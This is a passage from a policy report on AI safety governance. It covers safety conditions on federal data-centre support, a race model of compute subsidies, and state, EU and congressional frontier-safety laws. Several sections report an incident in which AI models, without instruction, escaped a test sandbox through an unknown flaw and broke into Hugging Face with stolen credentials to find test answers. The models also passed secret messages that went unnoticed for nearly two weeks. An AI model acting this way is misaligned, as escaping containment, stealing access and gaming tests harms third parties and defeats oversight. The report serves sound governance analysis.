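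President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, in *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). A term in a signed lease would have been harder to remove, because one party normally cannot change a lease alone, but a new administration could still decline to enforce it. A law would be more secure. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* points out that the Constitution gives Congress full authority over federal land, so Congress could require testing in every lease.

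### What governments ask for now

Trump's order offers help to data-centre projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power or have at least $500 million in committed investment. The help could include loans, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy what a project produces. The order has no terms on testing AI models or protecting their weights.

The day after the revocation, the Energy Department named four sites for data centres, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* explains that the department would judge bids on technological readiness, finances and plans for getting permits. The department's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers* specified that applicants would pay for everything at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site, so the government was offering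 a location and its connections but no funding.

The largest resulting project so far is at Paducah, Kentucky, where private companies plan to spend more than $100 billion on a 1.8-gigawatt campus and its power supply. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes promises to generate more electricity than the campus needs, but mentions no safety terms for AI models. Brookfield, an investment company, will develop and operate the campus, so any frontier developer that uses it will probably be a tenant.

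The federal government can add safety terms to a lease before signing it. In South Carolina, it has chosen the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026). At Oak Ridge, it is not accepting the proposals it requested (Pounds, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*).

Officials have been much more demanding about electricity bills. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), companies promise to pay for all the new power and grid upgrades their data centres need, even if they don't use the electricity. They also promise to create local jobs and help prevent blackouts. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). By July, 23 governors and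 187 utilities and data-centre developers had joined them, Tom's Hardware reported in *President Trump expands AI data center ‘ratepayer protection pledge’* (2026).

The pledge is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking it. It shows that leading developers will make expensive promises when they need power, although some may have expected to pay these costs anyway.

The US government also puts conditions on the use of its own computers. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) told the Energy Department to build a shared platform for scientific AI, including supercomputers that can train large models. Outside users must pass vetting and follow rules on cybersecurity, classified information, privacy and exports. The order does not require anyone to test the resulting models for dangerous abilities, even though biotechnology is one of the platform's priority fields. Vetting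 can keep out malicious users, but it cannot show whether a model trained by a trusted user could help someone make a weapon.

European governments offer similar benefits. In 2024 the European Commission awarded four start-ups eight million hours of supercomputer time and expected them to release their models for non-commercial use or publish their findings. Openness helps other researchers, but developers cannot recall model weights once people have downloaded them. The EU has less need to write safety duties into such awards, because its AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models sold there to assess and reduce severe risks. Britain's AI Growth Zones offer faster planning decisions and better access to power, and the government could attach safety terms to these benefits.

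### Faster power in return for better security

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a more explicit bargain in *Special Compute Zones*. The US government would create areas where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. It would speed up permits and help finance power plants, and in return developers would have to protect their models from state-backed hackers. IFP thought the security terms in Biden's order were too weak for this.

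Security on that scale adds to the safety tax, but access to power could offset the added cost. CNAS (2025) likewise urged the Energy Department to put security first when choosing sites and warned that power shortages could push companies to build abroad.

Based on IFP's figures, speed appears to be worth much more to developers than cheap electricity. A data centre built with Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years, and electricity cost about 5% of that yearly amount. Free electricity would save a developer about $560 per chip each year, while leaving the chips idle for one month to wait for a grid connection would waste about $940 per chip.

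This gives a rough idea of how much a government could ask for. A 20% monitoring overhead like OpenAI's, applied to all of a developer's work, would cost about $9,000 per chip over four years, as much as the developer would lose from nearly ten months of delay. If using a federal site saved the developer a year, it would still gain by accepting the monitoring. Free electricity for four years would cover only a quarter of the monitoring cost.

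Protecting a model from theft is only part of a safety framework. A model in a well-guarded data centre can still break out of its test environment, so the conditions would also need to cover testing and containment.

### Conditions on every kind of support

Congress could instead attach the same conditions to all federal support for data centres, including loans, tax breaks and fast permits. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes, among other conditions, that data centres run on renewable energy at all hours, pay the full cost of their power supply and hire local staff. Executives at the companies involved could not earn more than $5 million a year until Congress had passed comprehensive rules on data centres. None of the conditions concerns the safety of AI models.

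The enforcement plan would suit a safety condition well. A company that broke the rules would automatically have to repay support in proportion to the breach. Repeat offenders would lose all support, repay it with interest and be ineligible for more. Officials would check independent records, such as audited utility invoices, rather than accept a company's own word. Limits would apply to the parent company and all its subsidiaries together, as in ARI's proposed review.

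The CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American chip factories, helps explain why AI Now insists on binding terms. According to AI Now, many of the Act's conditions were not legally binding, and officials weakened them when they carried out the law. One binding condition barred recipients from certain joint research with "foreign entities of concern", and a company that broke it could have to repay everything it had received.

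Each condition on such a long list uses up some of the government's leverage. A developer that would accept safety testing in return for a tax break might refuse the whole package because of the energy rules, and the government would then lose the testing too. A government whose main concern is severe risk should therefore keep the list short. Losing leverage matters less to AI Now, which would rather end the subsidies altogether. *No Private Data Centers on Federal Land*, another AI Now Institute proposal, also calls for banning private data centres from federal land.

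Tax relief may be the strongest form of financial support to put conditions on. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed denying "bonus depreciation" to AI data centres that lack a green-building certificate. This tax break lets a company deduct much of the cost of equipment immediately instead of over several years (King & Spalding, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, 2026). The law firm does not expect the bill to pass in its current form this session, but a later bill could require an audited safety framework instead of a green-building certificate.

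Suppose a profitable developer buys $50 billion worth of chips, pays tax at 21% and can earn 10% a year on the money it keeps. Deducting the full cost at once, instead of in five equal yearly parts, would be worth about $1.7 billion to the developer, far more than Anthropic's Pentagon contract. A developer with no taxable profit would gain much less. If a cloud company owned the chips, it would get the deduction, so a safety condition on the deduction would have to cover the cloud company's customers.

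Federal loans have the same problem, since the borrower may be the company building the power plant. But lenders already inspect borrowers and can demand early repayment after a breach. If a federal guarantee cut the interest rate on a $10 billion loan by one percentage point, the borrower would save $100 million a year, which would give it a good reason to choose tenants that met the safety terms.

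A threat to close a whole campus would be hard to believe. Closing the one at Paducah would put 600 permanent jobs at risk and might leave investors with little return on $100 billion. Officials could more easily use daily fines or a temporary ban on large training runs.

### When cheaper computing makes AI less safe

Without safety conditions, public support for data centres might make AI more dangerous by helping developers build more powerful models. It might also make AI safer by giving them more computing power for tests and safeguards. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a mathematical model to work out when each effect is stronger.

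Developers in the model race for a single prize. Each buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety, with these results:

p = B · Xp^β

s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Xp, Xs | Computing power the developer uses for performance and for safety |
| p | Performance of its AI |
| s | Safety odds: the chance that it causes no disaster, divided by the chance that it does |
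| B, A | How productive the developer is at improving performance and safety |
| β, α | How strongly performance and safety respond to extra computing power |
| θ | How much harder safety becomes as performance rises |

Safety odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance of no disaster. The exponent θ represents the safety tax. If θ is zero, better performance does not affect safety, and if θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier.

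A developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and each developer loses d. Each unit of computing power costs r. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, so the chance of a safe outcome is the product of each developer's chance of not causing one. In another version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

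When the developers are identical, a higher price for computing makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Putting the first equation into the second shows why:

s = (A / B^θ) · Xs^α · Xp^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its safety odds change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When θ is greater than α/β, the exponent is negative and larger projects are less safe, so a price rise improves safety by making every project smaller. When θ is less than α/β, a price rise reduces safety, because cutting safety work lowers the odds more than building a weaker system raises them.

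The table gives a developer's chance of causing no disaster after it doubles one or both kinds of spending. The developer starts with a 90% chance, and its α and β both equal 0.5.

| What the developer doubles | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and performance | 91.5% | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| Performance only | 88.3% | 86.4% | 81.8% |
| Safety only | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

With θ at 0.5, doubling both multiplies the odds by 2^0.25, raising them from 9 to about 10.7. With θ at 2, it multiplies them by 2^(−0.5), lowering them to about 6.4. These figures show only how safety scales for one developer. In the equilibrium of a race, every developer would also adjust its spending to the price and to its rivals.

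Jensen and colleagues could not solve the full race with algebra, so they had a computer find the equilibrium for many combinations of values. They kept the patterns that held in every case they tested, so their claims are not mathematically proven.

Nobody knows θ for the most severe risks. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Bai and colleagues (2022) in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew. But a chatbot's refusal of bad requests is poor evidence about whether a much stronger model would escape its test environment. A government that supports data centres without conditions is therefore betting that θ is low.

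The size of that bet depends on what the government provides. Free electricity would cut the cost of computing by less than 5%. If a developer responded by buying 5% more computing for both purposes, then even with θ at 2 its chance of causing no disaster would fall only from 90% to 89.8%. A site that let it double its computing power would affect that chance far more.

### Giving one developer an advantage

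A government could instead lower the price of computing power for a single developer, perhaps the one with the best safety framework. In the model, a large enough subsidy makes a safe outcome almost certain, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can stop racing and use its subsidised computing power for safety.

That result assumes that developers value performance only because it helps them win. A real company would earn more from a better AI system, so it might keep pushing ahead after its rivals had fallen behind. The policy would also create a monopoly over a very powerful technology, a danger the model leaves out.

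A modest subsidy to a somewhat more careful developer can make a disaster more likely, because its rival cuts corners to keep up and the careful developer may not add enough safety to compensate. In one simulation, one of two developers expected to lose twice as much from a disaster as the other did. Giving a half-price discount to the less careful developer was safer than giving it to the careful one, whatever the value of θ. The discount eased the pressure on the developer most tempted to cut corners, and the careful one did not sacrifice as much safety to catch up.

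The result depends on the assumptions. The careful developer is the better choice at high values of θ if safety work is more productive and performance work is less productive. It is also the better choice if its rival thinks safety is extremely easy and only the winner can cause a disaster.

Most real subsidies to leading developers would be modest in this sense. Even the Paducah investment, which is private money, equals only about a ninth of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments. Officials therefore shouldn't assume that rewarding the most careful company with cheaper computing will make the industry safer. In Han and colleagues' race model, rewards went only to teams already playing the SAFE strategy, whereas a developer that receives a computing discount can spend the savings however it likes.

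### Subsidies that can be spent only on safety

A government could give developers computing power on condition that they use it for safety. As the table shows, doubling only safety work raises the chance of no disaster from 90% to 92.7%, whatever the value of θ. But this assumes that the developer doesn't change its spending on performance. Jensen and colleagues note that the same computing power can be used for either safety or performance. They leave to future research contracts that offer a discount in exchange for a promised level of safety.

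Suppose the developer uses 100 units of its own computing power for safety and 400 for performance, and the government gives it another 100 for safety. The developer could run its existing safety work on the government's units and move its own 100 to performance, which would leave safety at 100 units and raise performance to 500. With θ at 2, the chance of no disaster would fall from 90% to 87.8%, even though an auditor would find that every government unit had gone to safety.

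A much larger gift would help even if the developer did this. With 300 donated units, safety work would triple and the chance would rise to 92.6%. For smaller gifts, the condition also has to cover the developer's own computing power. The government could require the developer in this example to keep using 20% of its own computing power for safety and add the donated units to that. The requirement should be a percentage, because a fixed 100 units would soon be a small share of a fast-growing company's computing power.

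To check the percentage, officials would need to know how much computing power the whole company uses. Cloud invoices, chip purchases and electricity meters can confirm the total, and AI Now's rule on subsidiaries would stop a developer from hiding performance work in another firm. These records don't show what the chips were used for, so the developer would also have to keep a log of large computing jobs, and inspectors would compare a random sample of the entries with the code and data actually used. Running the donated share on a public supercomputer would make only that share easier to inspect.

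Inspectors would also need a definition of safety work, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. A simple rule would count monitoring, containment and tests for dangerous abilities as safety work, but exclude any job that changes the weights of a model the developer sells or plans to sell. Inspectors could verify this, though it would leave out some valuable safety training, which the government could support separately.

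A developer could still use up its quota by repeating the same easy tests. The agency should approve a test plan in advance, see the results, and have outside experts repeat some of the tests. A developer that diverted 30 of its 100 donated units would repay their value with interest, and one that falsified its log would lose its remaining units.

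## Writing a law that requires safety frameworks

A developer can refuse a subsidy and its conditions, but it has to obey the law wherever it does business. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require large developers to write a safety framework and follow it. Congress is considering bills that would do the same nationally and override the state laws.

### The laws so far

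| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who needs a framework | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | The same | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model over a compute threshold | In general, developers that offer a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP |
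| What they publish | The framework, and a report on each new model | The same | The same | Summaries where needed; the regulator gets fuller versions |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | Annual audit | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
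| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on severe risks | Relies on general employment law | Has its own protections | EU whistleblower rules apply from August 2026 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws requiring safety frameworks (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). New York's legislature rewrote its law, the RAISE Act, in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's. Illinois modelled its law on the other two and was the first to add annual outside audits, as Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026) explain in *AI*, a law firm's monthly report. Only California's law is in force until January.

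The EU's AI Act sets broad duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the safety chapter of its code of practice explains in detail how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, but not its enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

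South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP to assess and reduce risks and report the results to the government. The fine for ignoring an order to comply is at most 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. China requires security assessments and registration for many generative AI services before the public can use them. Those rules deal largely with content and exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. A Chinese national framework from 2025 discusses loss of control over AI, but it isn't binding.

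### Who is covered

California uses a compute threshold to identify the most capable models and a revenue threshold to exempt universities and small companies from the heavier duties. Developers above only the compute threshold must still publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.

A revenue test can miss a company that builds a dangerous model before it has anything to sell. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill to regulate frontier developers nationally, adds a spending test to address this. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, over the past three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Because a company has to meet both tests, a laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors, spent $4 billion of it on training and sold nothing would not need a framework. Replacing "and" with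 "or" would close this gap but would also cover companies that earn $50 million and spend little on AI, so the revenue threshold would have to rise. ARI's proposed federal review already uses an either-or test of this kind.

The bill's two-part test also leaves out some companies that state laws cover. For example, a developer with $600 million in annual revenue that trained a frontier model and spent $900 million on AI over three years would need a framework under California law but not under the FRONTIER Act.

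Compute thresholds go out of date as developers learn to train more capable models with less computing power. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Commission can also designate a model below it if the model's capabilities are high enough. The FRONTIER Act lets officials adjust the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but only upwards. That makes sense if the main worry is that ordinary models will soon cross a fixed threshold and the law will burden companies that pose little risk. But raising thresholds doesn't help if a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP turns out to be good at designing pathogens. A drafter who worries about both problems should let the regulator adjust the thresholds in either direction, with notice and a chance for companies to object.

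### Which harms count

The FRONTIER Act closely follows California's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping someone make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. For weapons, California counts "expert-level" help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The federal bill adds cyber weapons and counts any help that isn't publicly available.

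The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up across many incidents. If criminals used a model in 100 separate frauds that cost $20 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no incident would come near the limit. The EU's code covers more and includes harmful manipulation as a separate risk.

One reason to keep the list short is that a narrow mandate is easier to administer, according to Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. But Khan warns that nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. A law can still require a developer to say how it assesses such risks, but a court will find it harder to rule that the developer assessed them badly.

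A drafter also has to say whether the law covers models that a company uses only internally. California's law does, and it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to review its test results both before deciding whether to use a model internally and before releasing it.

### What developers must publish

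The central duty in California's law is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The words "comply with" turn a company's description of its own practice into a promise the state can enforce. The developer can still change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. The law mostly leaves it to the developer to decide whether the framework is good enough.

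Developers can black out trade secrets and information that would endanger security. Khan thinks these categories are broad enough to "absorb almost anything", and that an audit of whether a company follows its framework won't show whether it hid too much. Khan suggests listing exactly what a report must contain, giving the regulator a complete confidential copy and appointing someone to settle disputes over what to leave out. The EU already requires developers that follow the code to give its regulator much more than they publish. The FRONTIER Act would let officials set standards for justifying redactions.

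### What developers must report, and how fast

The Hugging Face breach is a good test of how a law defines an incident. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's models, without being told to, found a previously unknown flaw in a piece of software, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials to find the answers to a cybersecurity test.

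Under California law, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The breach injured nobody, so it did not qualify on that ground. It could still count if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it happened outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI could have disputed that the breach met these conditions, but it disclosed the breach publicly.

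The FRONTIER Act drops the requirement of injury, so the breach would probably have counted as a "loss of control". But the bill doesn't define that phrase, and a developer could argue that a model was never out of control if it left its sandbox for an hour and then stopped when told to. The bill could remove this ambiguity by defining an incident to include any unauthorised access by a model to a computer outside its test environment, though this would lead to some reports about trivial events.

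Reporting deadlines generally start when the developer learns of an incident, so a 72-hour deadline would not have shortened the nearly two weeks OpenAI took to notice its agents' secret messages. Such a deadline may even favour a company that monitors its models poorly, since the company doesn't have to report incidents it doesn't discover. The law should therefore also require developers to monitor internal models and keep the logs.

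### Who is protected for speaking up

Outsiders never see most internal models, so a regulator may depend on employees to learn that a company has ignored its own framework. California forbids developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must provide an anonymous channel for such reports. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A data centre engineer who notices that someone has switched off the monitoring would have to rely on other laws.

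The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists no whistleblower protections, although an earlier draft by the same sponsors had them. Extending protection to all employees and contractors would burden developers very little, since it would not require tests or delay releases.

### How large a penalty has to be

Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, or $1 million every eight minutes. A $1 million fine is therefore almost no deterrent unless there are many violations or the publicity hurts.

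A developer of this size that promised to monitor its models and then secretly stopped would save about $1.4 billion a year if monitoring costs 2% of revenue, as in the earlier comparison with the Pentagon contract.

| Rule | Largest fine for one violation that lasts a year |
|---|---|
| California | $1 million |
| Illinois | $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act, at $1 million a day | $365 million |
| EU, at 3% of revenue | About $2 billion |

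Only the EU's fine is larger than what the developer would save by cheating, and even then cheating loses money only if the developer has at least a two-in-three chance of being caught and paying the maximum. State lawyers could raise the totals by counting each unmonitored model or each day as a separate violation, but a court would have to agree. The power to withdraw a model from the market is a stronger threat than any of these fines.

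In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the duties, so a small legal office may face some of the richest companies in the world. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules alongside the US attorney general.

### The voluntary alternative

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. A classified test of cyber capabilities is used to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Hecht and colleagues note that the order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for developing or releasing AI.

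The order has the advantage of speed, and officials examining a model can draw on classified knowledge that no private auditor has. But its test for which models are covered concerns cyberattacks, so a model unusually good at helping with biological weapons might not be covered. Developers don't have to take part or publish anything. Officials had until August 1 to set up the process, and Spencer Fane reports that the date passed without public confirmation that they had.

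Developers may not have felt free to refuse, either. When the Commerce Department imposed its export restrictions on June 12, it gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to stop foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and produced code for attacking software, though Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could produce such code. To get the restrictions lifted, Anthropic agreed to give the government access to future models before release, share information about new ways around its safeguards and provide computing power for joint research. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions and set no criteria for doing so.

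The government obtained most of what a testing law would require, but from one company and on terms that officials can change whenever they like. In August, five senators asked the administration what standards it used to decide that a model was too dangerous and how a company could appeal. A statute would have to specify both the standards and the appeal process.

### The bills in Congress

| Proposal | Main provisions | Effect on the state frontier laws | Status in early December 2026 |
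|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Frameworks, outside audits, whistleblower protection | Overrides them for three years | Discussion draft, published in June |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frameworks, outside audits, emergency orders | Overrides them, with no expiry date in the official summary | Introduced in July, now under revision |
| Senate draft | Duty of care, power to block releases | Overrides them | In negotiation in September, with no published text |

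Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Its rules for frontier AI resemble California's and carry fines of up to $1 million a day. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), the bill would also give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

In July they returned with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it had five original cosponsors from the two parties. The bill would require more of larger developers. All frontier developers would have to publish reports on new models, and large ones would also need a framework and an annual audit. For the largest, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, licensed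 outside bodies would judge whether their precautions were adequate.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, which would make it harder to repeat June's 90-minute shutdown. An official could still try to restrict a model for another stated reason, such as ordinary export policy.

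Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that a draft Senate bill would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, and developers could challenge those decisions in court. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating the bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and they had not settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models.

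A duty of care can cover dangers that a framework doesn't mention, so a developer can't avoid it by promising little. But developers won't know exactly what it requires until courts have decided some cases. A power to block releases can be used sooner, but it doesn't by itself stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover internal use, though only once the danger was imminent and officials knew about it.

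Two more House plans appeared on November 19. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the other, which is still an outline. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January.

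### What developers want from Congress

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the common elements of the three state laws into a federal law that overrides state laws on the same risks. Developers would publish frameworks and pay for annual audits. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

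Seven weeks later, the Hugging Face breach exposed a gap in the plan. OpenAI had proposed that companies report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", but one of the models that broke out of the sandbox was an unreleased research prototype. The blueprint does call for periodic outside assessments of highly capable internal models, which might have found the sandbox's weaknesses beforehand.

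Khan's main criticism is that developers could be freed from state rules before working federal ones are in place. Congress can override state laws the day it passes a bill, but CAISI needs years to develop tests, and the private assessors that OpenAI wants hardly exist yet. Khan adds that since there are only about five frontier laboratories, it might be quicker and more independent for the government to assess them itself.

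The same gap could open under the FRONTIER Act, which would give developers a year from enactment to publish their first framework. If the override took effect at once, California could lose its power to enforce a framework already in force, and nothing would replace it for up to a year.

Anthropic published a rival plan eight days after OpenAI's. According to Khan, it resembles aircraft testing in that the government could block a model that failed its tests or order the developer to withdraw it. Both companies thus accept mandatory testing but disagree about whether a bad result should stop a release.

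### Whether federal law should override state law

Pre-emption occurs when a national law displaces state laws on the same subject. Congress doesn't have to use it. The Center for American Progress (2025) cites the Clean Air Act, which sets minimum federal standards and lets states adopt stronger ones. The Center also distinguishes pre-emption from a moratorium, which pauses state laws without necessarily replacing them.

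Congress has rejected the moratorium twice. The Senate voted 99–1 against it in July 2025, and lawmakers later left it out of the annual defence bill, as Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) recounts. The current bills are harder to dismiss because they offer federal duties in exchange.

Supporters of pre-emption want to spare developers from rules that differ from state to state. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told Axios that he asks the industry whether it wants regulation from 17 states or from Congress. The federal government also has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that states lack. Arnold and Amdur argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (2026) that Congress, not just the states, must act because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. That is a good reason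 for a federal law, but it doesn't by itself show that Congress should forbid states to go further.

The differences between state laws are not yet much of a burden for frontier developers. One framework can largely satisfy all three states' laws, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's 15-day deadline too. OpenAI describes the three laws as harmonised. Costs would rise if a dozen more states wrote conflicting tests, or if one state banned a model that the others allowed.

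Opponents fear that Congress will set a weak standard and then leave it unchanged for decades. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said that the Great American AI Act would turn the present floor into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups asked for binding federal standards that states could exceed.

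The complaint about weakness applies less to some bills than to others. The FRONTIER Act has larger fines than any of the state laws, requires an audit that California and New York don't, and includes a power to suspend models, which no state has. The stronger objection is that states could not respond if the bill missed something. States were first to require frameworks, and Illinois was first to require audits. If a federal ceiling had applied to California in 2025, Congress would have had no state law to copy.

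The way a pre-emption clause defines its subject can matter as much as how long it lasts. The Great American AI Act would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, and it defines development as what a developer does before deployment. States could still regulate how people use released models but would lose much of their power over unreleased ones. The sponsors said the three frontier laws would be "federalized". The FRONTIER Act is clearer because it names the subjects it takes over: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It also preserves general laws and rules on a state's own purchases. But its official summary describes a ban on "new" state obligations while naming the three existing laws as targets, so Congress should say plainly what happens to laws already in force.

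### What the next Congress could pass

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives them 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. The law firm expects hearings and subpoenas about how developers test their models. It also advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. That is sensible legal advice, but it could lead companies to put less in their safety frameworks.

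President Trump can still veto a bill. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats would need 34 more votes in the House and 12 more in the Senate to override him, and five more senators just to end a filibuster. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects this to push Congress towards lighter rules that the administration could accept. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the patchwork of state laws will survive the midterms, though a federal standard is now possible.

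Pre-emption is probably the most valuable thing Democrats have to offer, since the White House and OpenAI both want it. A bargain in which developers accept binding duties and states give up some of their power is therefore more likely than a federal minimum with no pre-emption at all. If lawmakers make that bargain, they can avoid Khan's gap by tying the loss of each state rule to the arrival of its federal replacement:

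> A state may not enforce a duty to publish a frontier safety framework, to have the framework audited or to report safety incidents once the matching federal duty is in force and the Secretary of Commerce has certified, after public comment, that the federal government has the staff and procedures to enforce that federal duty. Each certification ends after three years unless the Secretary renews it. State law applies in full until a certification takes effect and after it ends. State attorneys general may enforce the federal duties. This section does not limit state protections for whistleblowers.

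An administration that disliked the state laws might certify too early, so states would need the right to challenge a certification in court. Developers would object that state rules could return after three years. They could prevent that by helping the federal system work well enough for the secretary to renew the certification.

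## Setting minimum standards and checking compliance

The state framework laws let developers decide most of what their frameworks contain, so a company can comply with a weak framework. A government that wants good frameworks has to set a minimum standard and check whether each developer meets it.

Compliance assurance means checking that a developer follows its own framework. It would have revealed faults in Anthropic's early tests, some of which lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. But a developer whose framework covered only releases would have passed, even if its models broke into another company's systems during a test, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. Finding that gap in the framework would have required adequacy assurance, which means checking that the framework itself is good enough.

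### A floor that cannot fall

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, describes a federal regulator that would provide both kinds of assurance. It would cover any developer that has started training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The rules would apply to internal models as well as released ones.

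Each developer's framework would have to address five risk domains:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research and development
- harmful manipulation, including large influence operations
- autonomy, including misalignment and loss of control

For each domain, the developer would explain how it tests for the risk, why those tests are sufficient, which results require a response and when it will notify the government. The framework would also have to include conditions for stopping development or deployment, which four of the twelve policies in METR's comparison lacked. The regulator could add domains but not remove any.

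The regulator would review its minimum standards periodically, drawing on developers' commitments, CAISI's technical analysis, independent research and past examinations. It could accept a cheaper method if safety science improved, but it could never reduce the required margin of safety. This would stop developers from weakening their frameworks below the current minimum, which they can do when the frameworks are voluntary.

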